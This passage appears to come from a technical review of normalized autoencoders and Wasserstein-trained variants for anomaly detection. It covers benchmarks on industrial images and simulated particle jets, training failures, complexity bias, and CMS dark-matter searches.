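Yoon and colleagues also applied MPDR to MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, some with defects. They modeled features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels, and trained one model for all 15 kinds. MPDR's average AUC was 0.960, just below the 0.965 of UniAD, a specialized method.

Lendering, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *ReFP-AD*, ran the official MPDR code on VisA, a similar collection with 12 kinds of objects. With the default sampler settings, training was unstable and detection was close to chance. Tuning only the sampler raised the AUC to 0.865. This independent test shows that MPDR can work on new data, but that its published settings do not transfer reliably.

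Their own method first maps image features into a space where they are roughly Gaussian, which makes sampling easier, and then trains an energy-based model there with persistent chains. It reached an AUC of 0.986 on MVTec-AD and 0.973 on VisA. The comparison with MPDR is uneven because the new method uses much richer features, with 1,536 numbers per image patch instead of 272. Without the mapping, its AUC on VisA was 0.870, about the same as that of tuned MPDR.

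Lendering and colleagues also varied the number of sampling steps per update on MVTec-AD. With 10 steps the AUC was 0.547, barely above chance. It rose to 0.982 with 20 steps and 0.986 with 80. The energy network and the Gibbs formula were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the additional steps.

These tests used models related to the NAE. Das and colleagues and the CMS Collaboration have recently studied the NAE itself, but on particle jets instead of photographs.

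## Tests on simulated particle jets

Particle jets let researchers measure complexity bias directly. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider often knock out quarks and gluons, each of which produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Most jets start from a light quark or a gluon. Physicists call these QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. Most of their energy is in one core, or prong. A top quark often decays into three lighter quarks. If the top quark is moving fast enough, the three sprays overlap to form a single jet with three prongs, which takes more information to describe than a QCD jet.

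The jets are simulated, so researchers know the origin of each one. Either top jets or QCD jets can serve as the outliers. A detector that measures only complexity will find top jets among QCD jets but miss QCD jets among top jets.

Buss, Dillon and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Anomalous in LHC Jets?* that any jet has some chance of occurring in ordinary collisions, so no jet is strictly an outlier. They therefore define anomalous jets as those in regions of low density. QCD and top jets also overlap somewhat. A classifier that Das and colleagues trained on labeled examples of both had an AUC of 0.973, where perfect separation would give 1.

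### Swapping inliers and outliers

All the experiments below represent each jet as an image of 40 × 40 pixels. Each pixel records the momentum, perpendicular to the beam, of the particles that hit one small region of the detector. Researchers center and rotate each image and scale it so that its pixels sum to one. Only 1 to 2 percent of the pixels are nonzero.

In *A robust anomaly finder based on autoencoders*, Roy and Vijay (2019) trained a plain autoencoder on QCD jets. Its average error was lowest for QCD jets, higher for the two-pronged jets of W bosons, and higher still for top jets. This early result looked promising, but an autoencoder that simply copies complex jets less accurately would give the same order.

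Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, separated the two explanations by swapping which class of jet was used for training and which was the anomaly. Their autoencoder had an AUC of 0.912 for detecting top jets when trained on QCD jets. The same architecture, trained on top jets, had an AUC of 0.365 for detecting QCD jets, because it usually reconstructed QCD jets better than top jets.

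The reconstruction error grew with the number of nonzero pixels, and top jets have more of them. But the network trained on top jets reconstructed QCD jets better than top jets even when both had the same number of nonzero pixels. It had learned to copy the few brightest pixels and left out most of the rest, which loses more of a top jet than of a QCD jet.

Finke and colleagues then brightened the faint pixels before training. Taking the fourth root of every pixel value gave AUCs of 0.744 for top jets and 0.686 for QCD jets, so the detector worked in both directions. Giving all nonzero pixels the same value reversed the bias, with AUCs of 0.404 for top jets and 0.704 for QCD jets. However, none of these detectors found QCD jets better than a simple rule that flags images with few nonzero pixels. Good results in both directions can therefore come from preprocessing that changes which class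 is easier to reconstruct.

### The normalized autoencoder in both directions

Dillon and colleagues ran the same test with an NAE. They blurred the images slightly and trained the network on 100,000 jets of one class, first as a plain autoencoder for 300 epochs and then as an NAE for up to 50. The encoder had five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the decoder roughly mirrored it.

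Each sampling chain took 30 steps in the latent space and 30 in the input space. The step sizes and noise imply effective temperatures of 5 × 10^−7 in the latent space and 10^−10 in the input space, although the paper lists 10^−7 for the input space. In a later experiment with the same settings, the average error on QCD jets was 2 × 10^−6, or 20,000 times the implied input-space temperature. The input-space steps are therefore close to plain gradient descent, as they were on MNIST.

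The table gives the AUC and the background rejection at 20 percent signal efficiency. To compute the rejection, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 20 percent of the outliers, then divide the number of inliers by the number of false alarms. Random scores would give a rejection of 5.

| Inliers | Outliers | AUC, plain autoencoder | AUC, NAE | Rejection, plain autoencoder | Rejection, NAE |
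|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCD jets | Top jets | 0.875 | 0.91 | 68 | 80 |
| Top jets | QCD jets | 0.579 | 0.89 | 12 | 350 |

NAE training nearly removed the difference in AUC between the two directions. In Dillon and colleagues' map of the latent sphere, many regions had low error after plain training on top jets. After NAE training, only the regions occupied by top jets still had low error, because the sampler had found the others and training had raised the error there.

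The rejection of 350 looks surprisingly high for an AUC of 0.89. The errors on QCD jets formed two peaks, one far above the errors on most top jets and the other in the middle of them. The detector can therefore catch the first group with very few false alarms, but it can hardly tell the second group from top jets.

Training on top jets was also less stable. The sampler could collapse, in which case the errors of negative samples grew without limit and the sampled images degenerated. Dillon and colleagues stopped training when this happened and kept the version whose loss was closest to zero while the energies were stable. They needed no outliers to apply this rule, but they describe their general settings as a compromise between sampling quality, stability and detection performance, so outliers probably influenced those settings.

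### Dark jets

Swapping two classes tests only two kinds of outlier, and a detector could be tuned to both. Dillon and colleagues therefore also trained an NAE on QCD jets and tested it on two kinds of simulated jet from a hypothetical "dark sector" of particles that interact strongly with each other. Buss and colleagues had created both sets:

- In the Aachen jets, three quarters of the dark sector's particles escape the detector unseen. The jets are mostly sparser than QCD jets. Physicists call them semivisible jets, and the CMS Collaboration studied the same general type.
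- In the Heidelberg jets, the dark particles decay back into visible ones. Many of these jets have two prongs, which makes them more complex than QCD jets.

The same network must therefore detect outliers both simpler and more complex than its training data. Finke and colleagues write that the standard autoencoder cannot detect dark-matter jets at all.

Before training, Dillon and colleagues raised each pixel value to a power n. Small powers make faint pixels more prominent. If one pixel is 10,000 times as bright as another, the ratio falls to 100 at n = 0.5 and to only about 1.1 at n = 0.01. The results are averages over five runs:

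| Power n | AUC, Aachen | AUC, Heidelberg | Rejection, Aachen | Rejection, Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.795 | 15 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 0.746 | 0.796 | 38 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.789 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.767 | 0.78 | 41 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 0.755 | 0.790 | 41 | 30 |

The NAE ranked both kinds of dark jet above QCD jets at every power, so it was not simply measuring complexity. But its AUCs were much lower than those for top jets. Dillon and colleagues also give no results for a plain autoencoder on these jets, so the experiment does not show how much of the performance comes from normalization.

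The best power depends on the outlier. Lowering n from 0.5 to 0.01 nearly triples the rejection for Aachen jets and halves it for Heidelberg jets, because the power changes which QCD jets have the highest errors. At high powers, these QCD jets have extra structure and resemble Heidelberg jets, while at low powers they resemble Aachen jets. This illustrates Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the choice of coordinates affects which inputs have low density. In a reply to a referee, Dillon and colleagues wrote that they do not claim the network is insensitive to preprocessing. They suggest n = 0.2 as a compromise, but someone who had seen neither signal could not know that it was a compromise.

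### Higher AUC, lower rejection

In August 2026, Das and colleagues repeated the test on top and QCD jets with a similar network. They used six latent dimensions instead of three and trained the network longer, for 500 epochs as a plain autoencoder and 100 as an NAE.

| Inliers | Outliers | AUC, plain autoencoder | AUC, NAE | Rejection, plain autoencoder | Rejection, NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
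| QCD jets | Top jets | 0.895 | 0.904 | 106.9 | 74.5 |
| Top jets | QCD jets | 0.391 | 0.807 | 3.4 | 36.5 |

With QCD jets as outliers, the plain autoencoder ranked the two classes backwards, and NAE training corrected the ranking. This large effect agrees with the 2022 results. With QCD jets as the normal class, where the bias helps the detector, NAE training barely raised the AUC and cut the rejection by 30 percent.

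The two measures can disagree because the AUC covers every threshold, while the rejection depends on only one. To catch 20 percent of the top jets, the plain autoencoder wrongly flags about 9,400 of every million QCD jets, and the NAE flags about 13,400. Even if the plain autoencoder made no false alarms at this or any stricter threshold, its advantage there would add less than 0.003 to its AUC. The NAE made up for this by separating the two kinds of jets better at looser thresholds.

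For a collider search, the rejection often matters more than the AUC. New particles would be very rare, so physicists need a strict threshold to keep false alarms from vastly outnumbering them. By this measure, NAE training made the detector worse at finding top jets. The same happened with the Bayesian version, whose AUC rose from 0.896 to 0.913 while its rejection fell from 94 to 69. The classifier trained on labeled examples had a rejection of 585, far higher than either kind of autoencoder.

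Das and colleagues do not explain the fall. QCD jets with unusually high errors may have become more common, which would lower the rejection because it depends on the most extreme inliers. A fall is not inevitable, since Dillon and colleagues saw the rejection rise slightly in this direction.

### Comparing the learned densities with a classifier

Das and colleagues applied their dual-NAE test to jets by training one NAE on top jets and the other on QCD jets. They then compared the difference between the two NAEs' energies with a classifier's log-likelihood ratio. They also checked that the classifier's probabilities were accurate. For example, if it gives a group of jets a 70 percent probability of being top jets, about 70 percent of them should be top jets.

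The correlation between the two estimates was 0.851, compared with 0.987 in the toy problem, where the true ratio was known. The Bayesian version reached 0.878. These correlations are good evidence that the energies carry information about the densities, but some of the agreement reflects the difference between the classes. If two scores each separated top from QCD jets as well as the classifier does, followed equally wide Gaussians within each class, and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation over both classes would still be about 0.65.

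In the toy problem, the NAEs learned the temperature during training. With jets, training was much less stable, and many runs gave energy differences on the wrong scale, so Das and colleagues fixed the temperature by hand. They started near the average error of the pre-trained autoencoder and adjusted the temperature until a straight-line fit between the two estimates had a slope of about 1, settling on 6 × 10^−7.

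A slope of 1 is not independent evidence that the NAEs learned the densities, because the researchers chose the temperature to produce it. Choosing the temperature this way also requires examples of a second class. Das and colleagues suggest using simulated background and a hypothetical signal, and they invite better ideas for finding the temperature.

The chosen temperature also raises doubts about each density on its own. If the error is averaged over the 1,600 pixels, as in Dillon and colleagues' work, a temperature of 6 × 10^−7 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in every pixel, while the average pixel value in a jet image is 0.0006. Exact draws from the Gibbs density would therefore look like static, not jets. The dual-NAE test cannot detect this problem because both NAEs have the same noise, which cancels in the ratio.

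The sampler runs at a much lower effective temperature and produces images that look like jets. But a classifier easily distinguishes them from real jets, whereas in the toy problem a classifier could barely distinguish generated samples from real ones. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the high dimension and sparsity of jet images. The generated jets match real ones fairly well in mass and in measures of one- and two-pronged structure. The match is worst for top jets in a measure of three-pronged structure, the feature that most clearly distinguishes them from QCD jets.

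### Detection and accurate densities

With QCD jets as outliers, the 2026 NAE had an AUC of 0.807 and a rejection of 36.5, well below the 0.89 and 350 that Dillon and colleagues reported. Das and colleagues note that the earlier work did not consider the learned density, while they chose their settings to make the networks learn it correctly. This suggests a trade-off between learning the density and detecting outliers.

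Such a trade-off is possible in theory because top and QCD jets overlap, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a less accurate model can be the better detector when distributions overlap. The NAE's low effective temperature may help in this way by adding a penalty on simple jets.

The two studies used nearly the same effective temperatures. The 2026 settings work out to 4 × 10^−7 in the latent space and 8 × 10^−11 in the input space, so a more faithful sampling temperature cannot explain the weaker detection. The number of latent dimensions is a more obvious difference. The plain autoencoder had an AUC of 0.391 with six dimensions, compared with 0.579 with three, and NAE training then raised the six-dimensional model's AUC by more than in the earlier study.

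Das and colleagues also trained an NAE with three latent dimensions. Its generated jets matched real ones much less well than those from the six-dimensional version, especially in their three-pronged structure. This fits the idea that the settings that work best for detecting QCD jets give a poorer density, but Das and colleagues did not report how well this network detected outliers.

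## The CMS study of how training breaks down

Most NAE studies measure detection once, at the end of training. The CMS Collaboration measured the AUC throughout training without using it to update the weights. These measurements show how outlier reconstruction develops while the loss is still improving. The study came out in October 2025 and later appeared in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*.

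### A small network and a difficult inlier class

The inliers were 47,000 simulated jets from collisions that produce a top quark and a top antiquark. The researchers trained on 70 percent of them and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The outliers were simulated semivisible jets, covering a grid of mediator masses and invisible fractions. The mediator is a hypothetical particle that links the dark sector to ordinary matter, and the invisible fraction is the average share of dark particles that escape the detector.

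Earlier work had found that autoencoders can separate semivisible jets from light-quark jets. Top jets are harder to separate because, like semivisible jets, they have several prongs and can lose momentum to undetected particles, in their case neutrinos. Collisions that produce top quarks also produce W boson, light-quark and gluon jets, so the autoencoder has to learn several kinds of jet at once.

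Eight features describe each jet's shape, its mass, how its momentum is spread and how many prongs it has. The researchers rescaled each feature to follow a normal distribution. The network has five hidden layers, with six units in the bottleneck and ten in each of the others. Its 534 trainable parameters are far too few to memorize the roughly 33,000 training jets individually.

### Better reconstruction, worse detection

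The plain autoencoder's AUC rose early in training, then fell and settled close to 0.5. At the epoch with the lowest error on the top jets, it could not separate them from any of the semivisible jets in the grid. The common safeguard of stopping training when the error on held-out inliers stops improving would therefore select a useless detector here.

The researchers repeated the experiment with bottlenecks of five, four, three and two units and got consistent results, so the failure does not come from a bottleneck that is too wide. The failure also differs from the reversals on house numbers and QCD jets, because here the network reconstructed both classes about equally well.

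### Negative differences and diverging errors

The researchers then trained the same network as an NAE, with the loss

L = E₊ − E₋

where E₊ is the average reconstruction error on the training data and E₋ is the average on the negative samples. If the negative samples are held fixed, the gradient of this loss is the maximum likelihood gradient, up to a constant factor. But the value of L is not the negative log-likelihood, and a lower value does not always mean a better fit.

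The four-cell example shows the difference. Suppose half the data is in A and half is in B. As before, A and B have error 0, C and D share an error e, and the temperature is 1.

| Error e in C and D | Model's probability of C and D together | E₊ − E₋ | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −1.386 |
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.269 | −1.006 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.033 | −0.700 |

The likelihood improves from row to row, while the difference falls to its lowest value in the middle row and then rises. In that row, the model still puts over a quarter of its probability on outliers.

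The NAE's first failure was a negative difference of this kind. The CMS Collaboration considers it severe because it means the negative samples have higher errors than the data, so the model has not learned the data's distribution.

The second failure was divergence. When the error on the data could hardly fall any further, the loss could still decrease if the error on the negative samples rose. Around epoch 275, both errors began to grow without limit. Dillon et al. and Yoon et al. had seen the same problem.

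The sampler makes the divergence worse, because larger errors have steeper slopes and produce larger steps. For example, if the error is ax², a Langevin step multiplies x by 1 − 2aλ/T before adding noise, where λ is the step size and T the temperature. Once a exceeds T/λ, which is 2.6 with the study's settings, each step overshoots zero and ends farther from it than it started. The negative samples ended up at the edges of the region they were allowed to explore, so they no longer followed the model's density.

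A common remedy is to penalize the squared errors of the negative samples. Das and colleagues, who cite the CMS study, still use this penalty with maximum likelihood. They give the penalty a weight of 25,000 for jet images, compared with 1 in their toy problem, because the errors on jet images are so small.

### The log-cosh loss and a later collapse

The researchers tried a different remedy, which was to change the loss to

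L = log cosh(E₊ − E₋)

This function is zero when the two averages are equal and positive otherwise, so a negative difference no longer lowers the loss. It behaves like half the squared difference when the difference is small and roughly like the absolute difference when it is larger.

Training then ran for thousands of epochs without diverging. At first the difference between the errors shrank and the AUC improved quickly. The difference then stayed near zero while the AUC continued to rise, reaching a plateau around epoch 4,000. After that, the AUC began to fall, even though the difference stayed near zero and the error on the training data kept decreasing.

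The CMS Collaboration describes this third failure as a form of overtraining in which the region of low error expands beyond the training data and takes in outliers. The average error over the larger region can still match the average over the data. In the first row of the table, an extreme case, every cell has error 0, so the difference between the two averages is zero, but half of the model's probability lies on outliers. The third row has nearly the same difference but describes an excellent detector. The collaboration could not detect when the collapse began with any combination of the two average errors it tried.

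The log-cosh loss may contribute to the collapse. Its gradient is the gradient of E₊ − E₋ multiplied by tanh(E₊ − E₋), which has the same sign as E₊ − E₋. In the first row of the table this factor is zero, so training stops, whereas maximum likelihood would raise the error in C and D. In the other two rows the factor is negative, so if the negative samples are held fixed, each update moves in the opposite direction from maximum likelihood and makes the network reconstruct C and D better.

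The four-cell example is much simpler than the jet data, so it cannot show that this caused the collapse, but it does show that the log-cosh loss lacks part of what maximum likelihood provides. So the third failure is better evidence against this loss than against maximum likelihood.

### The Wasserstein distance as a stopping rule

To detect the collapse without using outliers, the researchers compared the training data with the negative samples directly. They used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

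W(p, q) = min E[‖x − y‖]

Here x follows p, y follows q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing x with y. For two batches of the same size, this means matching each training jet with its own negative sample to minimize the total distance within the pairs.

Suppose the four cells lie in a row, one unit apart. When e = 0, the model has a quarter of its probability in each cell. To match the data, the quarter in C must move two units to A and the quarter in D two units to B, so the distance is 1. It falls to 0.54 at e = 1 and 0.013 at e = 5. Unlike the difference in average error, the distance distinguishes the useless detector from the excellent one.

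A second formula for the same distance explains why it is more informative:

W(p, q) = max (E_p[f] − E_q[f])

The maximum is over all functions f that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The NAE's energy difference compares the two distributions' averages of just one function, the reconstruction error. Two different distributions can easily have the same average for one function, but not for all the functions that the maximum covers.

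In the NAE trained with the log-cosh loss, the Wasserstein distance rose clearly when the AUC began to fall. The researchers therefore propose stopping training when the distance first increases faster than a set threshold. The network detected semivisible jets well at epoch 3,000, before the rise, but less well at epoch 10,000. The rule requires no outliers during training, but its threshold is empirical, and a user with other data would have to choose a new one.

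### Training on the distance itself

The study then used the Wasserstein distance as the loss, which gave the Wasserstein normalized autoencoder (WNAE). It has the same Gibbs density as an NAE but is trained differently.

At first sight the distance has no gradient with respect to the weights, since it depends only on the positions of the training jets and the negative samples. But the weights determine where the negative samples end up. Each Langevin step follows the slope of the reconstruction error, so a small change in the weights changes the slope and moves the endpoint of the chain. One update works as follows:

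1. Start from the endpoints of the previous update's chains, and replace 5 percent of them with new random points.
2. Run 10 Langevin steps, recording how each step depends on the weights.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the endpoints and a batch of training jets.
4. Trace the gradient of the distance back through all 10 steps, and change the weights so that the endpoints would have landed closer to the training jets.

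Ordinary NAE training raises the error of the negative samples, whereas WNAE training changes the error so that the sampler draws better samples. WNAE training has no separate term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the training data. If the error of every input rose by the same amount, the slopes, the chains and the loss would stay the same. Detection would not suffer, because the ranking of inputs would also stay the same.

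### Results

The WNAE showed none of the three failures. In its training run, the distance first fell sharply as the negative samples began to resemble real jets, then declined slowly as the network learned finer details. The AUC was highest where the distance was lowest, so the stopping rule is to keep the version with the smallest distance on the validation jets.

Across the grid of signals, the WNAE's AUC was at least as high as that of every NAE in the study. Retraining the WNAE from different random starting weights changed its AUC by less than 0.02. The best NAEs also detected the signals well when training stopped at the right time, so the WNAE's main advantage is reliability rather than much better detection.

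The WNAE performed just as well when every hidden layer was wider than the eight inputs. This result extends the toy-problem findings for an NAE without a bottleneck to simulated physics data.

At the end of training, the negative samples closely matched the training jets in each of the eight features. This does not guarantee that the correlations between features also match, but the Wasserstein distance is computed over all eight together.

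The researchers also swapped the classes to test for complexity bias. They trained a WNAE on semivisible jets with a mediator mass of 2,000 GeV and an invisible fraction of 0.3, and used top jets as outliers. The AUC started high, fell as the network began to learn, and then rose again. The high initial value came from random weights and the different correlations between features in the two classes, so a good AUC alone does not show that a network has learned the inliers. The later rise is better evidence of learning because the fit improved and the distance fell at the same time. The CMS Collaboration concludes that the WNAE reduces complexity bias, though the test covers only one kind of semivisible jet.

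### How outliers entered the tuning

The study describes its training as fully signal-agnostic, and no outlier contributes to the loss. However, the researchers chose the sampler's step size, noise and temperature to maximize the AUC for semivisible jets against top jets. They made these choices with the log-cosh loss. To limit the bias, they required that, at the highest AUC, the negative samples match the training data in every feature and the Wasserstein distance be at its minimum.

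Much larger gradient steps produced higher AUCs, but the negative samples then matched the training data poorly. The researchers rejected these settings because the high AUC depended on where these signals happened to lie. Das and colleagues also found weaker detection when they chose settings to model the density accurately. In both cases, the settings that best detected a known outlier did not best fit the inliers.

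The eight features also reflect some knowledge of the signal, since the researchers picked them to bring out possible differences between ordinary and new jets. The AUCs may therefore be higher than a user should expect for a kind of outlier nobody considered in advance. The comparison between the plain autoencoder, the NAE and the WNAE is still informative, because all three used the same features.

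### Normalization without maximum likelihood

The WNAE keeps the NAE's normalized density but does not fit it by maximum likelihood. Its loss contains no log Z, and the normalization constant matters only because the sampler draws from a density that integrates to one. If the network reconstructs a large region of outliers well, the sampler draws many negative samples from that region, which increases the distance between the negative samples and the data.

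With unlimited data, accurate sampling and a flexible enough network, both methods have the same best solution, the data density, because the Wasserstein distance is zero only when the model's distribution matches the data distribution. Rescaling the features changes nonzero distances but cannot make the distance between two different distributions zero.

The two methods penalize an imperfect fit differently. Suppose a model wrongly puts a small share q of its probability on outliers at a distance D from the data. This lowers the average log-likelihood by about q nats, whatever D is, but raises the Wasserstein distance by about qD. The Wasserstein loss therefore penalizes outliers less the closer they are to the data, but an outlier that is very close in the eight features can still be physically important.

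Neither loss reliably removes a tiny region of high density. If q is a billionth and D is 10, the Wasserstein distance rises by only a hundred-millionth, however dense the region is. The risk is modest in eight dimensions, where making a region 1 percent narrower in every direction raises its density by only 8 percent. Images have far more dimensions, so the same narrowing raises density enormously. Good results on eight features are therefore weak evidence that a WNAE would rank images of house numbers correctly.

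The WNAE's loss also depends only on where the chains end, so training could in principle produce the failure that Nijkamp and colleagues found, in which short chains give realistic samples but the density is wrong. Continuing the chains between updates reduces this risk, and running much longer chains on the trained network would test for it.

### Costs and limits

Computing the Wasserstein distance takes about 90 percent of the time for each batch, and tracing gradients through the chain takes another 7 percent. The researchers used batches of 4,096 jets because smaller ones made the loss less stable. In their measurements, the computing time grew with the square of the batch size. With large batches, training can take up to ten times as long as for an NAE. As with an NAE, the extra computation is needed only during training.

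High-dimensional data are a greater obstacle. The distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points, or 256 times as many for eight features and 2^784 for the pixels of an MNIST digit. Even with a perfect model, a batch of negative samples would then be far from a batch of training images, and this sampling error could hide real differences between the distributions.

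The researchers suggest the sliced Wasserstein distance for such data. It projects both samples onto many random lines, computes the distance along each line and averages the results. Sorting the points gives the best matching in one dimension, so the computation is fast, and the rate of convergence does not depend on the number of dimensions. But a difference in a few pixels shrinks in random projections. If two sets of 784-pixel images differ by a shift of 1 in a single pixel, the average distance along a random line is only about 0.03.

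Contaminated training data are another problem. Simulated top jets contain no dark jets, but simulation differs from real collisions, so physicists may prefer to train on recorded data. If those data include anomalies, the WNAE learns them as part of the inlier distribution. Physicists could instead train on a control region, a set of collisions that should contain no signal, provided its jets are distributed like those in the search. They could also remove the jets with the highest reconstruction errors and retrain, perhaps several times. The researchers leave this method to future work. It could also remove rare but ordinary jets, which the retrained detector would then be more likely to flag.

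Semivisible jets become more like top jets in the eight features as the invisible fraction rises, and no training method can separate jets with the same feature values.

### Use in a search for dark matter

The WNAE grew out of a CMS search for semivisible jets. *Search for non-resonant production of hadronic semivisible jets* (2025), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, also describes the search. The CMS Collaboration's *Search for nonresonant production of strongly coupled dark matter in proton-proton collisions* (July 2026) reports the results. The search used collisions recorded between 2016 and 2018 and identified semivisible jets in two ways, with a supervised network trained on simulated examples of the signal and with the WNAE.

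Neither method found a significant excess over ordinary collisions, so the physicists calculated which mediator masses the data rule out at 95 percent confidence. The supervised search excluded masses from 0.5 to as much as 2.4 TeV, depending on the signal's other properties. (One TeV is roughly a thousand times the mass of a proton.) For jets with a higher invisible fraction, the WNAE search excluded masses up to 2.2 TeV, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 TeV for the supervised search on the same signals. These figures come from the abstract, but the paper's summary gives 2.0 TeV as the upper end of the WNAE's range, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

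Notably, the unsupervised WNAE does better than a supervised network on some signals. A supervised network can do poorly on signals unlike its training examples, and the WNAE was not trained on any signals. But the limits depend on simulated signals and on the whole analysis, including a second classifier that estimates the background. The search found no dark jets, so it cannot confirm that the WNAE would detect real ones.

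CMS physicists have also proposed the method for the trigger, the system that decides in real time which collisions to record. *Unsupervised Non-Parameterized Searches for Anomalous Events at CMS Using Wasserstein Normalizing Autoencoders*, a poster presented by Jet Zhang Yue, introduces a WNAE as a successor to the model in AXOL1TL, the trigger's anomaly detector. It reports that the WNAE detected anomalies better than the current variational autoencoder in preliminary studies. The team is also testing neural networks that estimate the Wasserstein distance, which would address the most computationally demanding part of training.

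The poster's target for use was 2026, but the Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger* mentions only variational autoencoders in its account of AXOL1TL. AXOL1TL has run since 2024. It has 50 nanoseconds to score each collision, so the engineers removed the decoder and computed the score from the latent values. A WNAE's score is its reconstruction error, so it would have to run both the encoder and the decoder within the same 50 nanoseconds.
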